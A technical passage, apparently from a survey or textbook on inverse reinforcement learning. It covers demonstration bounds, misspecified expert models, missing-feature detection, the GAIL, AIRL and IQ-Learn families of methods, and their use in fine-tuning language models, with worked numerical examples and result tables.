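The algorithm controls the first term. The second term is at most 2ε_R, because the absolute values of the entries of μ_E − μ sum to at most 2. Abbeel and Ng stated that their learner's loss from missing features is of order ε_R. Syed and Schapire, who called ε_R the representation error, gave an explicit bound for their own learner.

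In the three-action problem, the single feature plus a constant can reproduce the true reward to within 0.347, so the bound on the loss is 0.693. The soft-optimal learner loses only 0.035 because the entropy bonus spreads the remaining probability evenly over actions 2 and 3. A method that only matches features could equally well return (0.7, 0, 0.3), which never takes action 2 and loses 0.139.

The bound is useful when the reward omits many features that each matter little, such as seat comfort in a driving task. It is almost uninformative when a missing feature matters a great deal in a few states. Omitting a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian makes ε_R large, however rarely the expert comes near one.

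### The older demonstration bounds

Even with a complete list of features, the learner has only a sample average of each one. Abbeel and Ng proved that their learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrated trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and ε refers to expected reward scaled by 1 − γ. The number of states does not appear. A learner could therefore imitate an expert in a huge environment after seeing a tiny fraction of it, provided the features are right and the learner can plan in that environment.

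The bound uses the same sampling-error formula as the tolerance for an L1 penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, all k sample averages are within t of the true averages once m reaches log(2k/δ)/(2t²). Abbeel and Ng control the Euclidean distance, which can be up to √k times the largest single error, so they need t of order ε/√k. This adds the factor k to the bound.

That factor turns out to be unnecessary. The absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so sampling errors of at most t in the features can change the expected reward by at most t. The analysis of Syed and Schapire uses this fact. If planning is exact, the trajectories are long enough and no features are missing, their condition becomes

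m ≥ (18/ε²) log(2k/δ).

The constant is larger, partly because their features range from −1 to 1. The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Features | Trajectories, Abbeel and Ng | Trajectories, Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9,200 | 10,400 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,100 |
| 512 | 1,020,000 | 17,900 |

Syed and Schapire did not count this as an advantage of their algorithm. After corresponding with Abbeel, they concluded that the better analysis probably applies to the projection method too. Both bounds are also very conservative, since a few trajectories were enough in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld with 64 features.

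The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. If eight times as many features require only about a quarter more demonstrations, a researcher who is unsure about a feature should usually include it. This holds for performance in the expert's environment, but estimating each feature's weight is harder.

*Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* applies a similar method to question answering, where the demonstrations are correct answers and many questions have more than one. It assumes only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a limited class, and the number of demonstrations the method needs grows with the logarithm of the size of that class. Methods that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated answers can fail in this setting because they model which correct answer the demonstrator gives, and that choice may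 follow a complicated pattern that is irrelevant to answering correctly.

### Errors that shrink like d/n

Earlier results for the entropy-regularised method gave a bound on the excess loss of order 1/√n for n trajectories, so halving the bound required four times the data. In 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved this to order d/n for d features. Their theorem assumes independent trajectories of fixed length, bounded features and weights, and a soft-optimal value J that curves in every direction at w*. This curvature makes the weights unique. The theorem does not require the expert to visit every state, and it allows for misspecification, in which case the error is relative to w*.

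The theorem controls two quantities. One is the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, beyond what the best weights in the class achieve. The other is the squared error in the weights, measured as

(ŵ − w*)ᵀH(ŵ − w*),

where H is the Hessian of J. This measure counts an error in the weights by how much it changes behaviour.

The proof starts from the fact that the sampled loss and the true loss differ only by a linear term. Let Δ be the error in the expert's sampled feature expectations. The learner computes J exactly from the known environment, so

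sampled loss(w) = true loss(w) − w·Δ.

Sampling thus adds a linear term to the loss but leaves its curvature unchanged. If the true loss were exactly quadratic, this term would move its minimum by H⁻¹Δ, and the squared weight error would be ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. Each entry of Δ is of order 1/√n, so the product is of order 1/n. The excess loss is half as large, because the loss is flat at its minimum and rises only with the square of the distance from it. The slower bounds allowed for a change in the loss proportional to the size of Δ.

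The true loss is not quadratic, so the proof needs to limit how fast its curvature changes. The paper shows that the third derivative of J is at most a constant times the second, a property known as pseudo-self-concordance. Within a small ellipsoid around w*, H therefore changes by at most a factor of e. A concentration inequality then shows that, with enough data, ŵ lies inside this ellipsoid, so the quadratic calculation holds up to constants. The smaller the curvature, the more data this requires. Another version of the theorem needs no minimum sample size but has larger constants.

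In the three-action problem with two features, 100 demonstrations give an average divergence of about 0.01, but the individual weights are much less precise. Their true values are 1.946 and 0.693, with standard errors of 0.34 and 0.39. The expert takes action 3 only about ten times in 100, so that action's reward relative to the others is hard to estimate. The learned behaviour can therefore be almost right even when the estimated reward is off by half.

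The divergence between two similar policies grows with the square of the difference in their probabilities, so a divergence of order 1/n can leave a shortfall in reward of order 1/√n. The new result therefore describes how fast the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's, while the older bounds on the reward shortfall still shrink at their usual rate.

The same paper proves that no method can estimate the weights with an error that scales better in d and n when the environment is deterministic and the true reward is in the class. Even if the true weights are known to lie in a small neighbourhood, any method has, for some weights in that neighbourhood, at least a 50% chance of a squared error of order d/n. The proof packs at least 8ᵈ weight vectors into a small ellipsoid. They are far enough apart that an accurate estimate would identify the right one, but the experts they describe behave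 so similarly that no method can reliably tell them apart from n trajectories. The constant in this lower bound is only about 0.00015, so the upper and lower bounds agree on how the error scales with d and n but not on its size.

Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations and ignores the environment, also has an error of order d/n if d features describe the logarithm of the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning has the advantage when the reward is simple but the resulting policy is complicated. For example, a driver may have a few plain goals but a complicated way of reaching them in traffic.

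### When chance affects the outcome

The upper and lower bounds can differ when transitions are random. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads and 30% of the time takes the slower one, which adds one minute of delay. Further on, a barrier is closed half the time. When closed, it adds two minutes whichever road the driver took. The only feature is total delay.

The barrier's closures carry no information about the driver's preferences. However, the entropy-regularised method compares the average delay in the sample with the average delay it computes for the learner, so an unlucky run of closures makes the driver look more tolerant of delay. The choice of road contributes 0.21 to the variance of the delay, and the barrier contributes 1. The researcher therefore needs about 5.8 times as many trips as on a route without the barrier to reach the same accuracy. In general, an effective dimension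 replaces the number of features d in the upper bound. It equals tr(ΣH⁻¹), where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's trajectories.

Maximum likelihood avoids the problem because it depends only on the probability of each action in the state where the expert took it. Its effective dimension stays at d when the class contains the true reward. But with random transitions its objective need not be convex, so an optimiser may fail to find the best weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether any method is both as accurate as possible and practical to compute in this case.

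### Rewards without fixed features

A researcher who distrusts every list of features can assume only that similar states call for similar behaviour. Belomestny and colleagues analyse this approach for their canonical least-squares reward. They assume that the soft-optimal Q function varies smoothly with the state, and they fit the expert's policy with neural networks whose size grows with the data. If the state has D dimensions, κ measures smoothness and N is the number of observed steps, the squared error in the reward is of order

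N^(−2κ/(D + 2κ)),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of the same order. It holds even when the shaping term is fixed in advance, so the difficulty lies in estimating the policy, which no choice of penalty can make easier.

The next table shows how much more data it takes to reduce the squared error by a factor of 100 when κ = 2 (roughly, when the function's slope changes gradually).

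| Reward class | Increase in data |
|---|---|
| Fixed features that include the truth | 100 times |
| Smooth, one-dimensional state | 316 times |
| Smooth, four-dimensional state | 10,000 times |
| Smooth, ten-dimensional state | 10,000,000 times |

The rows can be compared only by growth rate, because the first counts whole trajectories, the others count steps along one long trajectory, and the two theories measure errors in different norms. Still, a robot arm with seven joints has at least seven state dimensions, so smoothness alone is a weak substitute for knowing the features. If a fixed list of features omits something important, more data cannot reduce the error below a certain level.

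### A wrong model of the expert

All these results assume a particular way in which the expert turns a reward into behaviour, and this assumption can be wrong even when the features are complete. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioural model. They argue that it will never match real people exactly, because a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. For example, people are often averse to risk, while the expert in standard models cares only about average reward. They also derive exact conditions on how far an expert may depart from each standard model before the conclusions about the reward become wrong.

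Some departures from the researcher's assumptions are harmless. If an expert values entropy twice as much as assumed, the recovered reward is half the true one (apart from shaping). Maximising it without an entropy term gives the same policies as maximising the true reward.

A wrong discount factor does more damage. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.5 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 two steps later, since 4 × 0.5² = 1, and so chooses each half the time. A researcher who assumes γ = 0.9 and knows the immediate reward will infer that the later one is worth 1/0.9², or about 1.23. The recovered reward reproduces the expert's choices exactly under the assumed discount factor, so neither more data nor more features would reveal the error. If the delayed reward were the expert's long-term health, the researcher would underestimate how much the expert cares about it by more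 than two thirds.

Skalse and Abate review several earlier attempts to measure or reduce such errors. Experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them. Freedman and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about which options the person had to choose from can be catastrophic. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that learning the behavioural model and the reward together from the same observations always allows degenerate solutions if the learner prefers the simplest joint explanation.

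Models that allow for human error usually assume the errors follow a fixed pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies an agent whose policy changes as it learns. A novice's early choices partly reflect ignorance, so a method that assumes a settled policy will infer the wrong preferences from them.

Imitation is less sensitive to such errors than inferring preferences is. If the true reward is in the class, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations earns what the expert earns, whatever led the expert to behave that way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the learner's shortfall is then at most a sampling error of order 1/√n plus a term for the entropy bonus, which the researcher can reduce by giving entropy less weight. This bound holds even if no reward in the class comes close to reproducing the expert's behaviour.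 But when a feature is missing, the learner's behaviour can be close to the expert's while the reward is wrong in a way that matters later, as in the three-action example.

### Detecting what is missing

The simplest check for a missing feature is to compare the learner with the expert on quantities that were not part of the fit. In the three-action example, the expert takes action 2 with probability 0.20 and the learner with probability 0.15. This gap of 0.05 is also the rate at which the loss would begin to fall if the researcher gave action 2 its own weight. Sampling error makes the gap hard to see in small samples. Only the 30% of choices that fall on actions 2 and 3 are informative, and the expected difference reaches two standard errors at about 120 total demonstrations.

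A researcher can run this check on a long list of candidate features, as an L1 penalty does automatically, but the check cannot work if the demonstrations are misleading about a feature.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem with robots that learn from people. In its main example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the distance to a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. This distance is one of the robot's features, but the demonstrations make it look unimportant. The robot therefore learns to keep the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

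Their model gives each feature an attention level aᵢ as well as a weight wᵢ, and the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(Σ aᵢwᵢφᵢ(trajectory)).

The demonstrations reveal only the products aᵢwᵢ. If a product is near zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have been paying attention to it, and no analysis of the same demonstrations can tell us which is true.

The robot therefore looks for neglected features and asks about them. It first computes how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when attending to it. Features differ in how much variation counts as large, so the researchers simulate many policies, some that optimise the feature and some that ignore it, and record how much it varies under each. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variation. A language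 model supplies a prior judgement of which features people are likely to care about in the task.

Finally, the robot tells the person what it is unsure about, for example how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that address it. When it fits the weights, it treats the first demonstrations as weak evidence about the neglected features and the new demonstrations as strong evidence. In a simulated task, a robot arm recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or further unguided demonstrations. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than after only watching the robot.

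How much a feature varies doesn't reliably show whether the person neglected it. If the laptop always stood at the far edge of the table, its distance from the cup would vary little whether or not the person was thinking about it, and the two simulated cases would look alike. The number of possible sets of neglected features also doubles with each feature on the list, so the method needs a short list.

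*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection but asks people to compare trajectories instead of demonstrating new ones. It uses the detected features to correct the robot's initial beliefs about the weights and to direct the person's attention to those features during the comparisons. Comparing trajectories takes less effort than guiding a robot arm, but each answer provides less information than a full demonstration.

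Both methods need a list of candidate features from a designer, a learned model or a language model. They can detect that the demonstrations neglected the laptop only if "distance to the laptop" is on the list. Rank minimisation can find features without a list, but only if the rewards change over time.

In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) note that choosing the features in advance is difficult, and that learning the entire feasible set takes too much data when there are many states. They instead penalise departures from a prior guess at the reward, so a wrong guess doesn't rule out the true reward.

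A researcher can treat a list of features the same way, by penalising rewards outside the class instead of forbidding them. In the three-action problem, the researcher can leave the weight on action 1 free and add a penalty of (λ/2)w₂² on a separate weight w₂ for action 2. The true value of w₂ is 0.693. The last column shows what happens when action 1 is no longer available.

| Penalty on the extra weight | Recovered w₂ | Probability of action 2 without action 1 |
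|---|---|---|
| Infinite (action 2 has no feature) | 0 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.69 | 0.67 |

With few demonstrations, a large λ keeps the estimate close to the one-feature fit, which did better on small samples in the earlier comparison. With more demonstrations, the researcher can reduce λ, and the error from the missing feature disappears.

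## Penalties that leave the form of the reward free

A researcher can let a neural network compute the reward instead of listing features, and choose a penalty that allows almost any reward. A plain squared penalty does this, but it treats a state-action pair the expert visits constantly the same as one the expert never visits. Ho and Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), whose penalty averages over the expert's data and therefore adapts to each expert.

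### The GAIL penalty

Converted from costs to rewards, the penalty is

ψ(r) = Σ μ_E(s,a) h(r(s,a)), with h(x) = x − log(1 − e^(−x)),

if every reward is positive, and infinite otherwise. The function h is very large near zero, falls to its minimum of 1.386 at x = log 2 ≈ 0.693, and then rises almost in proportion to x. On pairs the expert never visits, every positive reward costs nothing.

By the duality theorem, the price of a mismatch is the conjugate ψ*(μ_E − μ). The penalty is a sum over pairs, so we can maximise separately for each pair. The terms μ_E·r cancel, which leaves

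ψ*(μ_E − μ) = Σ sup over r > 0 of [μ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − μr].

Now write D = e^(−r), a number between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

Σ sup over D of [μ log D + μ_E log(1 − D)].

This is the best score a classifier can achieve at distinguishing the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, where D(s,a) is its estimated probability that a pair came from the learner. The score is the negative of the logistic loss. A learner that minimises ψ* is therefore trained to make its behaviour hard to distinguish from the expert's, and its reward for a pair is −log D(s,a).

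*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern code labels the expert 1 and the learner 0, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's labels. With the labels reversed, the same reward is written as −log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best classifier, D = μ/(μ + μ_E), and hence the reward

r = log(1 + μ_E/μ).

Putting this D back into the score, with m = (μ + μ_E)/2 for the average of the two occupancy measures, gives

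ψ*(μ_E − μ) = KL(μ‖m) + KL(μ_E‖m) − 2 log 2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum of the two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (many texts halve it). It is zero only when μ = μ_E, so unlike a small linear class, this penalty distinguishes the expert from every other policy.

If the expert chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learner picks uniformly at random, the best classifier's score is −1.237. The score would be −1.386 if the two agents were identical, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.150. The rewards for the three actions are 1.131, 0.470 and 0.262, respectively.

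The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it runs the current policy and adjusts the classifier slightly to separate the new data from the demonstrations. Then it adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward −log D, limiting how far the policy can move in one step. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, train a generator against a classifier in the same way.

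With continuous actions, the learner almost never repeats a demonstrated action exactly, so a classifier with no restrictions could memorise the demonstrations and give the learner no useful reward anywhere else. In practice, the method relies on the network giving similar values to similar state-action pairs, which restricts the form of the reward even though the penalty does not.

### A recipe for other divergences

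The same construction works for a whole family of divergences. Let t = μ/μ_E be the ratio of the learner's frequency to the expert's, and choose a convex function f of t. The divergence Σ μ_E f(t) is the price of mismatch that results from the penalty

ψ(r) = Σ μ_E [r + f*(−r)],

where f* is the conjugate of f. To see why, put this penalty into the definition of ψ*. The terms μ_E·r cancel again, and each pair contributes μ_E times the largest value of −tr − f*(−r). That value is the conjugate of f* at t, which is f(t) itself when f is closed and convex. Where f is smooth, the maximising reward is

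r = −f'(t).

Ho and Ermon give an equivalent construction that starts from the classifier. Any strictly decreasing convex classification loss yields a penalty, and the logistic loss yields GAIL's. *IQ-Learn* lists the rewards for the common divergences. The table adds the values of these rewards for the three-action expert and a uniformly random learner.

| Divergence | Reward | Against a random learner | At a perfect match |
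|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | log(1 + 1/t) | 1.13, 0.47, 0.26 | log 2 |
| KL from expert to learner | 1/t | 2.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 1 |
| KL from learner to expert | −1 − log t | −0.26, −1.51, −2.20 | −1 |
| Pearson χ² | 2(1 − t) | 1.05, −1.33, −4.67 | 0 |
| Total variation | ½ if t < 1, −½ if t > 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | Anything from −½ to ½ |

All of these rewards can be computed from one classifier. The classifier's log-odds that a pair came from the expert are an estimate of log(μ_E/μ), as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, and each reward is a different function of that estimate. The paper uses a language model to propose new functions, to try to make training more stable.

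The functions differ most where the learner's and expert's behavior rarely overlaps. The χ² reward falls without limit as the learner does something the expert hardly ever does. GAIL's reward never falls below zero, but it has no upper limit and is steep where the classifier is nearly certain that a pair came from the expert. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) connects this steepness to GAIL's unstable training, since a small change in the classifier's output can produce a very large gradient.

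Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which behavior is optimal as long as the task never ends early. If it can end early, GAIL's positive rewards encourage the learner to keep going, and rewards that are always negative encourage it to stop. *LS-IQ* notes that adversarial methods implicitly give zero reward after the task ends, which biases the learner toward continuing or stopping, depending on the divergence.

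### What the reward says once the learner succeeds

When the learner matches the expert, t = 1 and GAIL's reward is log 2 on every pair the expert visits, so a step towards the expert's goal gets the same reward as an unimportant detail of its style. On pairs that neither agent visits, the reward can take any positive value. Every smooth f has the same problem, because the reward at t = 1 is the constant −f'(1).

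Even before the learner matches the expert, the reward describes the current gap between them rather than the expert's aims. If the learner's probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the rewards are 0.63, 0.85 and 1.10. The action the expert takes least often has the highest reward because the learner takes it even less often than the expert does.

With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the learner maximises λH̄(μ) − ψ*(μ_E − μ). When λ is positive, the learner, as with the squared penalty, can no longer match an expert that has preferences, but the reward keeps some of the differences between actions. The last column gives the reward gap between actions 1 and 2 divided by λ. The correct value for a soft-optimal expert is 1.253.

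| λ | Learner's probabilities | Reward | Gap divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.453, 0.298, 0.249 | 0.934, 0.514, 0.337 | 0.420 |
| 0.1 | 0.644, 0.227, 0.129 | 0.736, 0.632, 0.575 | 1.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.694, 0.203, 0.103 | 0.698, 0.685, 0.679 | 1.228 |
| 0 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.693, 0.693, 0.693 | Undefined |

For small λ, the reward is close to log 2 plus λ times a reward that explains the expert. Near its minimum, the GAIL penalty is approximately a constant plus Σ μ_E (r − log 2)², so among the rewards that explain the expert, it selects the one with the smallest average square along the expert's path. In this example, that is the canonical least-squares reward, (0.45, −0.81, −1.50).

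In principle, then, a researcher could use a tiny λ, subtract log 2 and divide by λ. But at λ = 0.01 the classifier's probabilities for actions 1 and 2 are 0.498 and 0.504, and dividing by λ would multiply any error in the classifier by 100. At λ = 0 the final reward is constant, so rescaling can't recover any differences between actions. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so training a new agent on it would not push the agent toward imitating the expert.

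Total variation is an exception because it comes from an indicator penalty that only bounds the reward. The Wasserstein distance also comes from an indicator penalty, which limits how fast the reward can change between nearby pairs. *IQ-Learn* found total variation less effective than χ² or Wasserstein in its experiments, and found Wasserstein harder to stabilise in complex environments.

### Putting the policy into the classifier

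Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu, Luo and Levine, tries to keep the reward informative by changing the form of the classifier. Its probability that a pair came from the expert is

exp k(s,a) / (exp k(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's policy, which is known, and k is the function to be learned. At a perfect match the best classifier still outputs ½ everywhere. But now that requires exp k = π, so k is the expert's log-policy, which is a feasible reward for a soft-optimal expert. In the three-action example k is (−0.357, −1.609, −2.303) instead of a constant.

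The log-policy explains even a far-sighted expert as short-sighted, so it may transfer badly. AIRL therefore splits k into two parts, which with deterministic transitions are

k = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s).

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) says that g is meant to approximate the reward and h to absorb the shaping. The classifier's loss does not enforce this split if g can depend on the action, because g = log π and h = 0 fit just as well. The split is meaningful only when g depends on the state alone and the transitions meet the conditions described earlier.

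Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also aim for a uniquely defined reward. With Shannon entropy, the reward for a policy is its logarithm. They argue that an adversarial method's estimate of the expert is unreliable during training, so each round should move only part of the way towards it. If p is the current estimate of the expert's policy and π is the current target, the next target is proportional to p^η π^(1−η), with a step size η that shrinks over time. This averaging reduces the effect of errors in any single estimate. Their method outperformed RAIRL, an earlier adversarial method with the same kind of reward, in 30 of 32 configurations of simulated control tasks. The comparison concerns imitation, so it doesn't show that the log-policy is a good reward in a new environment.

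### The original GAIL experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid walk. They trained an expert on each task's true reward and sampled demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods that used rewards linear in fixed features, one with weights in the L2 ball and the other with non-negative weights summing to one. All the policies had the same network architecture, and GAIL and the two linear methods received equal amounts of interaction with the environment. The table gives the average true reward for some of the tasks.

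| Task (demonstrations) | Cloning | Linear, L2 ball | Linear, non-negative | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car (4) | −133 | −99 | −144 | −101 | −99 |
| Hopper (4) | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant (25) | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

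On the three classic tasks (Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountain Car), the linear classes often came close to the expert with very little data. In Ho and Ermon's results, the L2 ball did slightly better than GAIL in three of the four Mountain Car settings and one Acrobot setting, although they write that GAIL always did better on these tasks. The L2 ball's leads are far smaller than the variation between runs.

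On the four-legged Ant task, both linear methods scored below a policy that acts at random, which gets about −70, for every number of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon attribute this to a poor class of linear rewards, since imitation fails if no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour well. GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every setting on the larger locomotion tasks.

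Behavioural cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target. Ho and Ermon used an entropy bonus only on this task. With 18 demonstrations, a bonus weight of λ = 0.01 raised GAIL's score from −8.25 to −5.04, still below cloning's −4.76. With 11 demonstrations, the same weight lowered GAIL's score from −6.06 to −9.26. On the other eight tasks λ was zero, so a perfectly trained GAIL would have ended with a constant reward. The scores therefore measure imitation and provide no evidence about recovered rewards.

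GAIL used demonstrations efficiently but needed a lot of interaction with the environment. Training on Ant took 25 million state-action pairs, about as many as training the expert on the true reward.

### Squared rewards and IQ-Learn

*IQ-Learn* removed the contest between policy and classifier. Its main version uses a squared penalty averaged over the expert's pairs,

ψ(r) = c Σ μ_E(s,a) r(s,a)².

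Maximising (μ_E − μ)r − cμ_E r² for each pair gives r = (1 − t)/(2c), where t = μ/μ_E, and the resulting measure of mismatch is the Pearson χ² divergence divided by 4c. The GAIL penalty is nearly quadratic around log 2, so if c = 1 and the entropy weights are equal, this method and GAIL have almost the same objective once the learner is close to the expert.

The method then changes variables. Each reward has exactly one soft-optimal Q function, and we can recover the reward from it:

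r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

Q also gives the soft-optimal policy π_Q directly, so searching over Q instead of r makes it unnecessary to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. The penalised objective J(r) − r·μ_E + ψ(r) becomes

−Σ μ_E log π_Q(a|s) + c Σ μ_E r_Q(s,a)².

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, by the identity derived earlier. Only the second term depends on how the environment moves from state to state. With c = 0, the method reduces to behavioural cloning.

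This objective is not convex in Q everywhere. *IQ-Learn* proves that it is convex wherever the rewards are at most 1/(2c), and that the solution lies in this region because t is never negative. An optimiser can still leave the region before reaching the solution. With continuous actions, the sum in V is too hard to compute, so the method trains a separate policy to approximate π_Q.

With a single demonstration per task, the improvement over GAIL was large.

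| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The recovered rewards on Hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Correlation ignores scale, so this is compatible with rewards that shrink towards zero as the learner approaches the expert. The correlation was also measured in the environment where the expert acted, and *IQ-Learn* acknowledges that its rewards depend on that environment's transitions and don't transfer easily.

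### Why the penalty should cover the learner too

A squared penalty on only the expert's pairs has no finite solution if the expert never takes some action, and it can give large negative rewards to actions the expert rarely takes. If the expert takes an action once in 10,000 steps and the learner takes it once in 100, then t = 100 and, with c = ½, the reward is −99. For tasks with continuous actions, the *IQ-Learn* code therefore averages the squared reward over the learner's pairs as well.

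*LS-IQ* analysed that change. With equal weights on the two agents, the penalty is (c/2) Σ (μ_E + μ) r², and the best reward becomes

r = (μ_E − μ) / (c(μ_E + μ)),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In the example it is −1.96 instead of −99. The corresponding χ² divergence compares the expert with an equal mixture of expert and learner, so it is bounded too. A perfect match still makes the reward zero.

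Because the new penalty depends on the learner's policy, the learner should now maximise r + (c/2)r² plus entropy. *IQ-Learn*'s code left out the squared term. *LS-IQ* restores it with an additional learned function, but this correction made little difference in tests.

A second observation mattered more in practice. Up to a constant and a factor of c, the terms of the objective that involve r equal

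½ Σ μ_E (r − 1/c)² + ½ Σ μ (r + 1/c)².

The reward is thus a least-squares fit to a target of 1/c on the expert's pairs and −1/c on the learner's. These targets imply that the largest possible discounted total reward is 1/(c(1 − γ)). *LS-IQ* uses this value as the target for Q on the expert's data, and clips the targets for the learner's data to the range of possible totals. The fixed target introduces a bias and has only an intuitive justification, but it improved performance significantly.

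The known targets also provide a value for the states in which a task ends. *IQ-Learn* set this value to zero, and its learner often failed to reach the goal in a toy task where a moving point had to avoid a region that ended the episode. The learner succeeded with the corrected value.

*LS-IQ* matched or beat GAIL, *IQ-Learn* and two other methods on six locomotion tasks with 1 to 25 demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's results are therefore no longer the best obtained with a free-form reward on such tasks, although the later methods also build on their duality argument.

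### Language models

A language model that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time is also an agent. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transitions are deterministic. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is then behavioural cloning. Li and colleagues prove that, without discounting, this fine-tuning is equivalent to *IQ-Learn*'s objective after a simplification, so a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for every token. They extract this reward, subtract a baseline and use the result for further reinforcement learning.

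Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the squared term and fine-tuned models on summaries, translations and school mathematics problems. Performance was slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the answers were more varied. They also tested how well a text's total reward predicted its score on standard measures of quality. For summaries, the rank correlation with one measure of overlap with a human summary was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for rewards read from an ordinarily fine-tuned model. For mathematics it was only 0.17. The two models' rewards probably differ because maximum likelihood leaves a function of the state undetermined in Q, and the squared term fixes it. GAIL was much harder to use, because it needed a model that had already learned from the examples and was very difficult to stabilise on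 one model family.

The reward loses information when the learner matches the expert, which causes trouble here during training as well as afterwards. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a language model to reason from expert answers, using a critic trained to identify which answers came from the expert. They report that as the model improves, the critic approaches random guessing and its rewards become noisy and uninformative. To address this, they show the critic an expert answer and a model answer to the same question together, and allow it to label the pair a tie. The resulting method beat the best alternative that used no answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 on general mathematics.

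PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), applies GAIL's classifier to eight numbers that describe each answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The classifier is logistic and uses these numbers, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is a demonstration, so a researcher can see from the coefficients what raises it. When the model's answers match the demonstrations, this reward is also constant, at −log 2.

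They used a stronger language model to write 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters. A third model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The win rates exclude ties.

| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 64.6% |
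| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising the two ratings directly | 73.8% | Not tested |

PARED improved the fine-tuned model by about seven points using the same 4,000 demonstrations the model was fine-tuned on. Directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings made the fine-tuned model worse. The demonstrations evidently contain information, missing from the ratings, about how much of each property is appropriate.

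A separate test shows the limits of such a reward. For children's answers, Wiliński and colleagues' classifier ranked a demonstration above another model's answer 91% of the time. But when it was used to choose the best of 16 answers from that model, its choice beat a random one in only 62.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. For adults, the figures were 83% and 54.1%. The 16 answers were often similar, which probably explains part of the difference. The classifier had also learned to tell the expert from the model, which is a different task from ranking the model's own answers.
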